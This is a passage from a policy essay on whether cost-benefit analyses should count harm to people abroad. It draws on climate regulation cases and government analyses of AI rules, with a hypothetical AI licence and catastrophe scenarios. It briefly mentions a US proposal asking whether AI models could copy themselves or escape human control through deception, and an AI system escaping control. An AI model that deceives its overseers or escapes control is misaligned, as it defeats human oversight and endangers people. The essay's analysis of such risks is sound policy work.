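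The clearest decision in favour of a global figure is *Zero Zone v. Department of Energy* (2016). Makers of commercial refrigerators challenged new efficiency standards, arguing that the department had compared global benefits with only national costs. The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, upheld the standards. It held that Congress had allowed the department to consider the social cost of carbon, and that counting worldwide benefits was reasonable because American emissions affect the climate everywhere. The court added that the manufacturers had not identified any foreign costs the department had missed.

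The ruling allows a global figure but does not require one. The remark about foreign costs suggests that an agency counting benefits abroad should also subtract costs abroad, such as the AI licence's $15 billion.

In 2016 the Bureau of Land Management required oil and gas companies on federal land to capture more of their methane. It repealed most of that rule in September 2018, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, after the Trump administration had told agencies to consider only domestic climate effects. Using a domestic value for methane helped the repeal pass its cost-benefit test. In *California v. Bernhardt* (2020), a federal district judge in California struck down the repeal, partly because the bureau had abandoned the working group's global estimates for a figure that most economists considered unsound. The judge reasoned that an executive order did not excuse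 the bureau from using the best available science.

That decision rejected an analysis that counted only Americans, but it did not bar agencies from adopting a domestic figure with a better explanation. As a district court ruling, it also did not bind other courts. Three months later a federal judge in Wyoming struck down the original 2016 rule. He held mainly that the bureau had exceeded its powers, but he also faulted it for not considering domestic costs and benefits separately.

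After Biden restored the global figure, two groups of states led by Louisiana and Missouri sued to stop agencies from using it. In February 2022, a district judge in Louisiana barred the administration from relying on estimates of global damage. The Fifth Circuit suspended his order the next month, and the Supreme Court declined to intervene. Both suits failed because the Eighth Circuit in 2022 and the Fifth Circuit in 2023 held that the states lacked standing in the legal sense, meaning the right to sue. The courts found that the estimates alone had not injured the states, which would have to wait to challenge a particular rule that relied on them. Neither appeals court decided whether the global figure was lawful.

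### From a domestic figure to no figure

President Trump signed Executive Order 14154 on his first day back in office in January 2025. The order disbanded the working group again, withdrew its estimates, and directed EPA to consider removing the social cost of carbon from all permitting and regulatory decisions. Any estimates that agencies still made had to follow the 2003 version of Circular A-4.

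The White House turned this into instructions in May 2025. Clark (2025), in *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154* (memorandum M-25-27), told agencies to check first whether a statute requires them to consider greenhouse gases. If none does, they should generally stop considering them. If one does, they should do the minimum it requires and limit the analysis to domestic effects, unless the law requires more. Where court rulings require agencies to estimate the tonnes emitted, they should report that figure without giving it a monetary value.

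Clark expected agencies to need a money value in "few to none" of their decisions. If an appeals court required one, he said, the agency should ask the Department of Justice about nonacquiescence, a doctrine under which the government declines to apply an appeals court's ruling to other cases.

The memorandum limits the analysis to domestic effects, a decision about standing that Clark justified as a way to put the interests of Americans first. It also rejects the use of money values, which is a separate decision about evidence. Clark's list of uncertainties includes how far human emissions are changing the climate, how warming affects the economy, how technology will develop, and which discount rate to use. These affect estimates of damage in Texas as much as in Bangladesh, so rejecting money values removes harm to Americans from the monetary totals along with harm to everyone else.

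NHTSA also cited uncertainty when it gave carbon no value in 2006, and the Ninth Circuit rejected that reason. An agency today might try to distinguish that case on the ground that NHTSA had set its standards to maximise monetised net benefits, and argue that an agency deciding on another basis has less need for a complete count of costs and benefits. That argument would be harder to make for a repeal that the government defends by citing the money it saves.

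### The repeals of 2026

EPA had already applied the new approach in June 2025, when it proposed to repeal limits on carbon dioxide from power stations. Chemnick (2025) reported in *EPA leaves social cost of carbon on the cutting-room floor* that the agency's regulatory impact analysis put no dollar value on the extra climate damage.

A larger repeal followed on 12 February 2026, when EPA rescinded its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare. This endangerment finding was the legal basis for limiting emissions from cars and trucks. EPA claimed that ending the vehicle standards would save Americans more than $1.3 trillion, according to the journalist Steven Jones (2026) in *EPA Emissions Repeal*. On 14 September, EPA repealed key parts of the power plant rule, for a claimed saving of about $310 billion, and proposed to repeal the rest. In late October, the president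 announced the end of a rule on methane from oil and gas drilling, citing $45 billion in savings (Compton 2026, *Trump announces end of Biden-era methane rule, citing $45B in savings*).

McDonald (2026), in *EPA's Misleading Claim of $1.3 Trillion in Deregulatory 'Savings'*, points out that the $1.3 trillion leaves out every benefit of the vehicle standards, so it is not a net benefit. She adds that the repeal could cost billions of dollars by one of EPA's own calculations. That loss excludes climate damage, which EPA gave no value in its analysis, so it would fall on Americans, mainly through higher spending on fuel.

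*Losing the Endangerment Finding*, a series of articles from the Washington research institute Resources for the Future, explains how EPA reached a more favourable result. The agency counted only the first two and a half years of a vehicle's fuel savings and omitted local air pollution. It also omitted climate damage, arguing that the uncertainty in the estimates was larger than the small amount of warming the repeal would cause.

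The institute replies that small changes from many policies add up, and that analysts should show the uncertainty instead of dropping the effect. This argument is even stronger for AI. The licence lowers the chance of catastrophe by 1 in 100,000. Experts disagree about that chance by far more, yet the reduction is worth $34 billion to Americans alone. If an agency ignored every effect smaller than the uncertainty around it, almost no precaution against a rare disaster would have any measured benefit.

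### Whose climate damage the outside estimates count

Several outside groups have calculated that the repeals cost more than they save. Whether Americans themselves lose depends on how much of each group's total is climate damage abroad.

SEJ's *Trump Admin Used Bad Logic To Justify Killing Auto Emission Rules* (2026) reports that economists writing in the journal *Science* found errors in how EPA had treated fuel savings, the price of technology and mileage, and that correcting these would cancel the claimed economic benefits of the vehicle repeal. This finding does not depend on climate damage. All three corrections concern the budgets of American drivers and manufacturers, so they belong in a domestic-only analysis.

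The totals from Resources for the Future are harder to interpret. In August 2026 it estimated that repealing standards for cars and other light vehicles would cost more than $700 billion by 2050, including climate damage. It described this as a cost to "Americans" in one place and to "society" in another. In November it estimated that the vehicle and power plant repeals together would forfeit over $3.4 trillion in climate and air-quality benefits, more than five times the cost savings. About $780 billion of this comes from air pollution, which leaves at least $2.6 trillion of climate damage.

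The $2.6 trillion almost certainly includes damage abroad. At EPA's partial domestic value of less than $20 a tonne, it would take more than 130 billion extra tonnes of carbon dioxide to cause that much harm in the United States. That is more than 25 years of the country's total emissions, at about 5 billion tonnes a year, and the repeals affect only part of those emissions. Even if the domestic value were doubled, the required tonnage would be too high. Domestic damage alone could reach $2.6 trillion only if it were valued at one of the much higher recent estimates.

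Counting only Americans would therefore shrink the total greatly, but it would probably not reverse the result for the two repeals together. If 9 percent of the climate damage falls on the United States, that share is about $230 billion. Adding the $780 billion from air pollution gives roughly $1 trillion, compared with cost savings of around $700 billion. For the power plant repeal, the institute estimates that the lost health benefits alone are more than double EPA's claimed savings.

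The result for the vehicle repeal is less certain. If the $700 billion net cost includes more than about $770 billion of worldwide climate damage, leaving out the 91 percent that falls abroad would turn the cost into a saving. That much damage is quite possible, given that the two repeals together account for $2.6 trillion. The same test applies to the $670 billion net loss reported in Knowledge at Wharton's *The True Cost of Scrapping Vehicle Emissions Standards* (2026).

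### Why no value is different from a domestic value

A domestic-only analysis can justify a costly rule. Suppose a rule would prevent 100 million tonnes of emissions in 2030 at a cost of $1 billion. The benefit is $23 billion at EPA's global value of $230 a tonne and $1.5 billion at a domestic value of $15, so the rule passes either way. If the agency assigns no money value to the emissions, its cost-benefit table shows a cost of $1 billion and no monetary benefit, even though Americans would be $500 million better off with the rule.

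Declining to use a money value need not have this effect. The Center on Global Energy Policy's *The Social Cost of Carbon Is Gone*, by an economist who worked on the Biden administration's estimates, argues that the number was never meaningful because nobody can predict how economies and technologies will change over centuries, and modellers can produce almost any figure by swapping one reasonable assumption for another. But the author does not conclude that governments should ignore the harm. Governments work to stop the spread of nuclear weapons without knowing exactly what a nuclear war would cost, and the European Union adopts strict climate rules without putting a price on the damage.

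This approach works only if something else replaces the missing number, such as an emissions target or a legal duty to reduce a danger. The United States has no binding national emissions target, and M-25-27 does not provide a substitute. When an agency compares a repeal's savings in dollars with climate damage described in words or in tonnes of emissions, it is likely to give the savings more weight.

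If officials treated the AI licence the same way and decided that the chance of catastrophe was too uncertain to value, its apparent loss in a domestic-only analysis would rise from $26 billion to $60 billion, the licence's full cost to Americans. A cheaper licence with the same effect, costing Americans $30 billion, would pass a domestic-only test by $4 billion if the risk were valued, but would show a loss of $30 billion if it were not. In that case, Americans who wanted the cheaper licence would gain nothing by persuading the government to count foreigners, because the analysis would leave out American lives too.

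## Whom governments have counted in their analyses of AI rules

The AI licence in the earlier sections is hypothetical, but governments have analysed several real AI rules. Officials usually estimated some of the costs, in money or in hours of paperwork. They described the most serious dangers only in words, so they rarely had to decide whose deaths to count.

### The European Union's AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The proposal banned a few uses of AI and set requirements for "high-risk" ones, such as software that sorts job applicants. The Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021) compared five options, from a voluntary label to requirements for every AI system. The Commission chose to regulate high-risk systems and encourage voluntary codes of conduct for the rest.

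To estimate the costs, officials listed the tasks each requirement would create, estimated the hours, and multiplied by the average wage in the information and communication sector. Data checks, documentation and information for users came to a little over €10,000 for each AI system. Companies would do some of this work anyway, so officials lowered the figure to between €6,000 and €7,000, or roughly 4 percent of the assumed cost of developing an average system. They expected 5 to 15 percent of systems to be high-risk. On that basis, suppliers would pay between €100 million and €500 million in 2025, plus about €100 million for outside checks.

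These totals leave out human oversight, which would cost each business using a high-risk system another €5,000 to €8,000 a year. Haataja and Bryson (2021) point out in *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?* that the Commission also excluded some costs that its supporting study had covered.

The European Commission counted costs according to where a product was sold, regardless of the supplier's nationality. An American company selling recruitment software in Germany would face the same requirements as a German one. Officials assumed that developers would pass their costs on to users, in which case Europeans would bear most of the cost even when the supplier was foreign.

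The one large benefit that officials cited in money came from a 2020 analysis, which suggested that a common EU framework on AI ethics could add €294.9 billion to the EU's output and 4.6 million jobs by 2030, compared with separate national rules. This gain comes from having common rules, and it goes to the EU. It is hundreds of times the annual compliance cost, so it would have determined the result of any simple comparison of costs and benefits. But the Commission scored each option against its objectives with up to three plus signs, rather than subtracting costs from benefits.

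The assessment does not put a monetary value on safety. Officials wrote that every option aimed to reduce deaths, injuries and damage, but they did not estimate how many deaths any option would prevent. The gravest example they gave in their discussion of safety was software that runs critical utilities, and they did not discuss an engineered pandemic or a loss of control over AI in that discussion.

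People outside the EU appear in the economic analysis mainly as business rivals. Officials called the European market "highly attractive not just for European firms but also for competitors from third countries". They came closest to discussing effects abroad in a reassurance about competitiveness: "on third country markets, EU companies would not be obliged to fulfil the criteria". A European firm could therefore sell hiring software in Brazil that was too discriminatory for the EU market. The Commission's analysis of costs, safety and competitiveness includes no estimate of how such sales would affect Brazilian job applicants, or of how much safer the Act might make anyone abroad.

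During negotiations, the European Parliament and the member states added the parts of the Act most relevant to catastrophe, which are duties for developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". The 2021 assessment does not estimate the costs or benefits of these duties because they were not in the proposal. When the Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone and simplify parts of the Act, it published a staff document on the expected savings instead of a full impact assessment.

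### A reporting rule for the largest American models

The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, proposed in the Federal Register (2024) that companies report quarterly on their most powerful AI models. The rule would have applied to anyone in the United States who trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations or owned a very large computing cluster. They would have had to answer questions about their security and tests for dangerous abilities.

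The bureau came closer to discussing an AI catastrophe than the European Commission had. It wanted to know whether models could help non-experts make biological weapons, copy themselves, or escape human control through deception. But it gave no estimate of how likely these outcomes were or how many lives were at stake. The benefit it described was a better-prepared defence industry, partly because the proposal relied on the Defense Production Act, a law about supplying the military.

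The only cost estimate was 5,000 hours of work a year, or $1 million at $200 an hour, shared among at most 15 companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security did not count benefits to people abroad. It considered foreigners as possible adversaries and industrial competitors, although it also warned in its press release of abuses that "could undermine global security and stability".

A domestic-only analysis could easily have justified this rule. At $10 million per life, and counting only US residents, the benefits of a $1 million rule match its cost if it lowers the yearly chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone by 1 in 3.4 billion. If everyone in the world counts equally, the threshold is 1 in 82 billion. The choice of whom to count would change the result only if the true reduction lay between those two numbers. The main uncertainty is whether the government would have acted on what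 it learned from the reports, since the reports alone would not make anyone safer. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the proposal in January 2025, before the bureau had issued a final rule.

### The export rule of January 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) had much larger economic effects. It required a licence to send advanced AI chips, or the trained parameters of the most capable closed models, to any country. Eighteen allies and partners could obtain most of what they wanted. The Bureau would generally refuse licences for China and other countries of concern. Most other countries faced a national cap equal to roughly 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips over three years, with exceptions for small orders and approved data centres.

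In the section on regulatory costs, the Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that exporters would submit 800 more filings, which comes to about 400 hours of work at its rate of about half an hour per ordinary application. It did not put a dollar value on American companies' lost sales or the extra cost to foreign buyers. In May 2025, the docket (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025) showed 67 public comments but no supporting documents.

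The bureau explained its exceptions for trusted buyers by writing that AI in trusted hands could bring benefits "in the United States and across the globe", including better health care and education. The interests of people abroad therefore influenced the design of the rule, even though nobody quantified them. The bureau described the dangers mainly as threats to American security. It mentioned weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and the surveillance of other countries' citizens, but it did not estimate the value of protecting anyone, American or foreign.

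Giving foreigners standing could have made this rule look better or worse. A domestic-only analysis would include losses only to American sellers and shareholders. A global analysis would add the losses of companies in India or Brazil that could not buy enough chips, but also any reduction in the risk of catastrophe for Indians and Brazilians. Without an estimate of that reduction, nobody can tell which effect is larger.

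On 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced in a press release that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. It called the policy "ill-conceived and counterproductive" and stressed American leadership in AI. The Government Accountability Office concluded in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the rule was still legally in effect a year later, because the department had not completed the rescission, and that the announcement of non-enforcement was itself a rule that the department had to submit to Congress. The department did not ask for comments or publish a comparison of costs and benefits before setting aside the worldwide licensing system.

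### California and Britain

California has analysed rules closer to ordinary consumer protection, which the state's privacy regulator approved in July 2025. They cover automated decisions about people, risk assessments and cybersecurity audits. The law firm Goodwin (2025) notes that the regulator removed the words "artificial intelligence" from earlier drafts, but that the rules still affect many AI systems.

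The California Privacy Protection Agency's economic assessment of the draft rules estimated that they would cost California businesses about $3.5 billion in the first year. The main benefit it valued in money was lower losses from cybercrime. In its statement of reasons, the agency also argued that the rules would give consumers more control over their data, since consumers are poor judges of the risks when companies process it out of sight. Both benefits concern harms to individual consumers rather than catastrophes.

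California requires this kind of assessment when a rule's yearly effect on Californian businesses and individuals exceeds $50 million. Effects on people outside California do not count towards that threshold. The dispute that followed was also about effects within the state. The state chamber of commerce, CalChamber (2025), objected that the draft exceeded the agency's powers and would harm consumers, and it asked for changes to both the rules and the economic assessment.

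British officials looked for wider economic effects than the European Commission had. In the annexes to its evidence on AI regulation, the UK government criticised studies that stop at compliance costs, including the one behind the EU's assessment. Its list of what they miss includes higher consumer prices, the burden on small firms and changes in public trust, but not large-scale accidents or attacks. The main volume covers foreign effects in the form of trade. Companies that sell AI across borders may face extra costs if British rules differ from those elsewhere. Those costs would belong in a domestic-only analysis if the companies' owners were British.

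### How AI rules avoid a full analysis

In the United States, a rule needs a full regulatory impact analysis if its effects reach a yearly threshold, and benefits count towards that threshold as well as costs. The threshold is now $100 million, but it was $200 million when the bureau proposed its reporting rule. The bureau recorded only 5,000 hours of paperwork and put no value on safety, so the proposal fell far below the threshold. If the bureau had valued American lives and expected the rule to lower the yearly chance of catastrophe by 1 in 17 million, the benefit would have reached $200 million. An agency that leaves catastrophe out of its estimates can therefore avoid the analysis that would require it to value catastrophe.

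Other exemptions concern national security. Under US law, agencies need not publish a draft and invite comments for rules about military and foreign affairs, and the order on regulatory analysis also excludes many of these rules. The order does cover rules on exports of civilian goods, including AI chips. A separate provision of the export control law exempted the export rule from the usual comment period, so the bureau also did not have to analyse the effects on small businesses. In Europe, the AI Act does not apply to purely military systems, so an assessment of the Act would not cover their dangers.

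Legislatures can pass AI laws without the detailed economic assessment that California's consumer privacy rules went through. In September 2025 California adopted SB 53, its main law on AI catastrophe, which requires large AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. California has no equivalent assessment for SB 53. Legislative staff in Sacramento and Washington mostly estimate what a bill will cost the government, not how many lives it might save.

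### Why officials have not valued a catastrophe

Officials may have a good reason for leaving the number out. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI is harder to analyse than medicines or climate change. A drug regulator knows what liver damage looks like and has to estimate how often a drug will cause it. With advanced AI, analysts cannot list everything that might go wrong, and past experience is a poor guide to disasters that have never happened.

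A simple model from insurance multiplies the expected number of catastrophes per year by the average loss from each. Standing affects only the average loss, so an agency that has neither a scenario nor an estimate of the losses cannot apply a rule on standing.

Carpenter and colleagues propose that one group write detailed disaster scenarios while insurance underwriters separately estimate their likelihood and cost. Decision-makers would combine the results, and the groups would repeat the exercise as new dangers emerged. The US government already does something similar for terrorism. It has asked insurers what they would lose if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta, with the wind blowing from the southwest.

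In that exercise, insurers estimate the losses from an attack but not its probability. An analyst of an AI rule also has to judge how much the rule changes that probability, and the mathematical model cannot show that underwriters would judge this well. A regulator could still use the loss estimate alone in a break-even analysis.

### Whether standing has decided anything yet

Standing does not appear to have decided the outcome for any of these rules. The European Commission went ahead with its rule without estimating lives saved anywhere. The US government dropped its export rule because it thought the rule would hurt American leadership in AI, and it never objected to who would benefit. Critics of California's rule argued about costs to Californians.

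Omitting the benefits of preventing catastrophe distorted the analyses more, although it may not have changed the outcomes either. Suppose the EU's requirements cost €600 million a year, the top of the Commission's range including outside checks. If each life is valued at €10 million and only the EU's 450 million people count, the requirements would justify their cost by lowering the yearly chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone by 1 in 7.5 million. Counting the whole world lowers that threshold to about 1 in 137 million. Rules for recruitment software may not reduce the risk at all, and counting foreigners would then add nothing. Europeans' own safety would be enough to justify the cost if rules for the most powerful models reduced the risk by far more than 1 in 7.5 million, as they might.

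## Arguments for and against counting people abroad

No AI rule has yet depended on who has standing, but some climate proposals nearly have. When EPA proposed the Clean Power Plan in 2014, it expected $30 billion of climate benefits in 2030 and $7.3 billion of costs. *Foreign Impacts and Climate Change* (Rowell 2015) points out that only $2 billion to $7 billion of those benefits would have gone to Americans. If EPA had counted only Americans, the rule's benefits would still have exceeded its costs, but only because the agency also expected cleaner air to improve Americans' health. In a 2015 draft, the U.S. Forest Service found its plan to allow new coal mines in Colorado acceptable when it counted only Americans, but thought that doing nothing might be better when it counted everyone. The agency later dropped the domestic estimate, lowered its forecast of emissions and still recommended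 the mines, according to *Think Global* (Howard and Schwartz 2017).

How much each argument about standing matters for AI depends on who would die. A "worldwide disaster" kills everyone, while in a "disaster abroad" an American AI system kills half of all people outside the United States and 1 percent of US residents. Suppose the AI licence from the earlier sections lowers the chance of either by 1 in 100,000, and again costs US residents $60 billion and people abroad $15 billion. Lowering the chance of the worldwide disaster prevents about 3,400 American deaths in expectation, worth $34 billion. Lowering the chance of the disaster abroad prevents about 34 American deaths in expectation, worth $340 million, and about 39,300 deaths elsewhere.

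### Whom a government acts for

The economists Gayer and Viscusi (2016) make the fullest case for a domestic count in *Determining the Proper Scope of Climate Change Policy Benefits in U.S. Regulatory Analyses*. They argue that cost-benefit analysis leads to better policy when the people who pay are also the people who benefit. For example, a state that cleans a river for its own residents will do too little for the states downstream. The federal government can correct this with a matching grant, which lowers the state's cost so that it cleans as much as the whole country would want. But no foreign government pays part of the American bill for cutting emissions. Gayer and Viscusi therefore see no reason to give foreigners full standing, especially as these policies need the political support of the citizens who pay for them.

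Payment cannot be the whole reason people have standing, though. Gayer and Viscusi note that paying cigarette taxes gives smokers no extra say over public spending. On this view, people have standing because they belong to the political community that bears the cost. That is a claim about representation. Legal Planet's *Whose Benefits Count?* (2014), replying to an earlier version of the paper, treats the choice between domestic and global standing as a policy decision, not a matter of economic method.

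A government's duty to represent its residents also has limits. A company's directors work for its shareholders, but they may not poison a neighbouring town's water to raise the dividend. This limit hardly matters in the worldwide disaster, because a government that counted only its residents would still buy any licence that cost them less than $34 billion. In the disaster abroad, the same government would spend no more than $340 million to lower the chance that its own companies kill 3.9 billion people.

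Some critics of the global carbon figure asked only that agencies report a domestic figure alongside it. In *How much will climate change rules benefit Americans?*, Dudley, Fraas and colleagues (2016) reasoned that the global figure is relevant to negotiations but that Americans bear large costs. The same group wrote a letter to *Science* called "Domestic duty". Howard and Schwartz, who also cite a 2014 essay by Susan Dudley and Brian Mannix, describe the group as wanting at least equal emphasis on the domestic figure. Reporting both figures is easy to accept for AI, but officials would still have to choose which one to act on.

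### What American statutes protect

Gayer and Viscusi also make a legal argument. The Clean Air Act is meant to protect the nation's air and population, and the executive order on regulatory review refers to the American people. When EPA banned asbestos products in 1989, it left out the costs to Canada, and a Canadian mining company objected. A federal appeals court held in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991) that the agency did not have to consider effects on people outside the United States.

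In reply, Legal Planet's *The Social Cost of Carbon* (2018) cites section 115 of the Clean Air Act, which covers American pollution that endangers people in a foreign country, as evidence that Congress cared about harm abroad. Gayer and Viscusi think the section does little more than invite foreign representatives to hearings, and only if their country gives the United States similar rights, but they accept that the Act does not forbid a global figure. Rowell thinks agencies should check their authority statute by statute, and sometimes provision by provision, before they count foreign effects.

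These arguments constrain officials who apply an existing law. Congress would probably have to pass a new statute to create an AI licence, and could specify in that statute whom the licence should protect. The wording of the Clean Air Act doesn't help Congress decide whether to include Kenyans.

### Consistency and the fear of vast transfers

American ozone pollution kills Canadians every year, and Rowell notes that US analyses value those deaths at zero. Yet under the working group's carbon figure, a threat to a Canadian from American carbon dioxide could justify about $4.7 million of American spending. Gayer and Viscusi object to the same inconsistency with mercury and sulphur dioxide. They know of only one other US analysis that counted foreigners' benefits, a 1980 study of uranium mills that included Canadians and Mexicans, and EPA left foreigners out of its own uranium rule three years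 later. They warn that counting benefits globally for every policy would redirect large resources against the wishes of the people who pay.

The AI licence shows how large the transfers could be. If every life has the same value, a global analysis of the worldwide disaster would support precautions that cost Americans up to $820 billion to reduce the risk by 1 in 100,000. That is about $2,400 per US resident, of which only about $100 would pay for the resident's own safety.

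The inconsistency over Canadians could equally be a reason to start counting their ozone deaths. Céline Guivarch and colleagues answered the *Science* letter in *Social cost of carbon* (2016), calling climate change a special case because a tonne of carbon does the same damage wherever it is emitted. Harm from an AI system that escapes human control could cross borders just as easily. Agencies already count some foreigners. Howard and Schwartz note that when the Department of Transportation sets fuel economy standards, it gives costs to Toyota's American operations the same weight as costs to Ford. They dismiss the fear of impoverishing the United States as a slippery-slope argument, although they state that fear more strongly than Gayer and Viscusi do.

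### Compensation that nobody will pay

Economists usually defend cost-benefit analysis on the grounds that if a rule's total benefits exceed its costs, the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off. Within one country, taxes and government payments can provide some of that compensation, and people who lose from one rule may gain from the next. But if an American licensing rule makes Kenyans safer and software more expensive for Americans, no system exists to tax the Kenyans and compensate the Americans. On this view, foreign gains should therefore not offset domestic losses.

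But the test requires only that compensation be possible, and governments seldom compensate the losers at home either. The objection also assumes that Americans are entitled to run the risk and that foreigners should pay them to stop. If foreigners are instead entitled to safety, Americans would have to compensate them for the risk of going without the licence. In the worldwide disaster scenario, Americans could not afford this, because they would gain $26 billion while people abroad would lose $85 billion, even at income-scaled values. In the scenario of a disaster abroad, Americans would gain about $60 billion and foreigners would lose about $35 billion on the same scale, so Americans could afford to compensate them. But if there is no way to pay, foreigners bear the risk without compensation.

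### Equal worth, and harming versus not helping

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein ran the White House's regulatory office when the working group chose its global carbon figure. In *Climate Change Cosmopolitanism* (2022), he considers four arguments for that figure and puts most weight on two, a moral one and the strategic one about reciprocity. His *Climate Justice in Theory and Practice* (2025) starts from the premise that each person counts equally, wherever and whenever they live. He takes this from John Stuart Mill, who wanted people to be as impartial between themselves and others as a benevolent spectator.

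Sunstein considers nationalism perhaps the most important difficulty with counting people abroad. He notes that people in Britain do not think they owe Ethiopians as much as they owe each other. Someone can hold this view and still believe in equal worth, just as parents can look after their own children first without thinking other children matter less. If every government protects its own people, everyone has a protector. But this division of labour fails when an American AI model causes a disaster abroad, because Kenya's government, for example, cannot inspect an American laboratory or stop it from training a model.

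Sunstein also argues more narrowly that a nation that harms another should take that harm into account. Harvard Law School's *The Social Cost of Carbon* reports his view that such a country is obliged to stop and to pay compensation. This obligation does not depend on treating foreigners as fellow citizens, since a person can have a duty not to harm strangers without having a duty to help them.

A common objection to counting people abroad is that it treats nations as if they were people. If Americans pay for past greenhouse gas emissions, for example, many who did nothing wrong will pay many who were never harmed. This objection is weaker for an AI licence, which takes effect before any harm and mainly burdens the developers who create the risk and their customers. A better objection is that everyone imposes small risks on others, for instance by driving. But drivers and pedestrians can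 vote to change traffic laws, while people abroad have no vote on how the United States regulates AI.

The claim about harm gives foreigners standing when the United States regulates its own developers, whichever disaster their systems might cause. Spending money to protect Kenyans from a Chinese model or a natural pandemic would be aid, so the claim does not cover it. This limit partly answers the worry about vast transfers, because a country can count the people its companies endanger without accepting an unlimited duty to give aid.

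### Harm that comes back

Harm abroad can reach Americans through trade, investment, migration, war, disease and the deaths of citizens overseas. Howard and Schwartz argue that these connections make it nearly unworkable to isolate a domestic share of climate damage. Sunstein accepts that the connections are real but does not think they justify using the global number. Harm that reaches Americans is domestic harm, so a domestic-only analysis should include it, but it is hard to measure. In 2022, Legal Planet knew of no good models of how climate damage abroad would affect Americans who live, invest or trade there.

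For the worldwide disaster, this harm adds little, because the analysis already counts every American as dead. It could matter more for the disaster abroad. Suppose the loss of half the world's other people cut US output by 10 percent forever. At a discount rate of 3 percent, that would cost about $109 trillion, and a 1 in 100,000 reduction in the risk would be worth $1.1 billion. If survivors went to war with the country whose AI had caused the disaster, and the war killed a tenth of that country's residents, preventing those deaths would add $3.4 billion. Each million Americans living abroad would add about $50 million. Together, these additions make the domestic benefit more than ten times the original $340 million, but still far less than $60 billion.

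### A duty under international law

In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, law professors Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that states already have a duty to regulate AI to reduce the risk of human extinction. They base this duty on the human right to life and the precautionary principle, which they treat as a general principle of international law. The precautionary principle holds that scientific uncertainty does not justify delay when the harm might be irreversible. Nobody knows the probability that AI will cause human extinction, but experts generally agree that it is not zero.

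Lawyers still dispute what the precautionary principle requires, as Druzin and colleagues acknowledge. The right to life may not give standing to people abroad. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects people within a state's territory and subject to its jurisdiction. The committee that monitors the treaty said in 2018 that a state also has duties to people abroad whose lives its activities directly and foreseeably affect. But the committee's comments are not binding, and the United States has long denied that the treaty applies outside its territory.

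A duty to residents alone would be enough to require regulation to prevent a worldwide disaster, but whether regulation is required to prevent a disaster abroad depends almost entirely on whether the duty extends across the border. Even a duty to regulate wouldn't determine how much to spend, so officials would still need some way to compare costs with lives.

### What residents would pay to protect foreigners

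As in the acid rain example, even a domestic-only analysis can include what residents would pay to prevent harm abroad. Rowell separates two questions that the working group had run together: where the harm happens, which she calls scope, and whose preferences count, which is standing. An analysis can be global in scope while giving standing only to Americans. Its total is then:

residents' willingness to pay = harm at home + internalization factor × harm abroad

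The internalization factor is the share of foreign harm that residents treat as their own. With a factor of zero, the formula gives the domestic carbon figure, which was $3 to $9 a tonne when Rowell wrote, and with a factor of one it gives the global figure of $37, even though foreigners have no standing. Rowell and Wexler (2014), in *Valuing Foreign Lives*, recommend residents' willingness to pay as the default way to value foreign lives. This approach also answers the democratic objection, because the preferences it counts belong to voters. Resources' *The Strategic Costs of Carbon Emissions* notes that similar altruism underlies the practice of counting benefits to future people.

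Gayer and Viscusi accept the principle but expect the factor to be well below one, because people spend far more on themselves than on charity. Estimates based on foreign aid vary enormously. Kopczuk, Slemrod and Yitzhaki calculate in *Why World Redistribution Fails* that US aid implies a weight as low as 1/2,000 on the welfare of people in the poorest countries, unless the government expects nearly all the money to be wasted. Dana's *Valuing Foreign Lives and Settlements* (2010) cites a later version of their work for an average weight of one-eighth. He thinks aid understates people's concern because they hope others will pay, fear corruption and often do not know what is happening abroad. Private gifts and remittances from the United States to developing countries reached $95.2 billion in 2005, though remittances mostly reflect concern for relatives.

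Dana also ran two online surveys of Americans. In the first, about 400 people each read about an unnamed city in the United States, Europe, Africa, Southeast Asia or Latin America, where several thousand residents would probably die in a heat wave unless a charity could move them. Respondents chose how much they would give, from less than $1 to more than $5,000, in brackets that Dana coded from 1 to 7. The American city had the highest average, but only the Latin American city was significantly lower, by 0.77 points. The second survey, of about 275 people, described a historic city facing a flood that its residents could escape. Cities in Asia and North Africa scored significantly below the American one, but a European city did not. In every version of both surveys, at least 65 percent of respondents offered $1 or more.

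Dana concludes that Americans value foreign and American lives similarly, and that agencies are wrong to assume Americans place no value on foreign lives. The evidence for the second conclusion is much stronger than for the first. The lower brackets were $1 to $10, then up to $50, then up to $100, so a gap of 0.77 points could mean a severalfold difference in dollars. With about 80 people per version and a strict test of significance, the heat wave survey could also have missed sizeable differences. Almost 90 percent of respondents were white. A gift to one city also differs from a permanent cost imposed by regulation.

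People may also care more about those abroad than their governments' decisions suggest. In the introduction to a 2015 symposium on foreign lives, Rowell and Wexler describe the psychologist Paul Slovic's "prominence effect", in which a concern such as national security crowds out humanitarian values that people sincerely hold. An official deciding on an AI licence while worried about a rival country's progress might be especially prone to it.

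### When concern counts twice

Rowell's definition of a fully global analysis includes both what foreigners would pay for their own safety and what Americans would pay to protect them. Adding the two can count the same benefit twice.

Suppose a rule costs Americans $26 billion and brings people abroad $24 billion, a total loss of $2 billion. If Americans value each dollar of foreign gain at 30 cents, counting their concern adds $7.2 billion and turns the loss into a gain of $5.2 billion. But foreigners might care about Americans just as much. Counting their concern about the American loss subtracts $7.8 billion, leaving a total loss of $2.6 billion. Equal concern on both sides increases gains and losses by the same proportion, so it cannot turn a net loss into a net gain the way counting concern in only one direction can.

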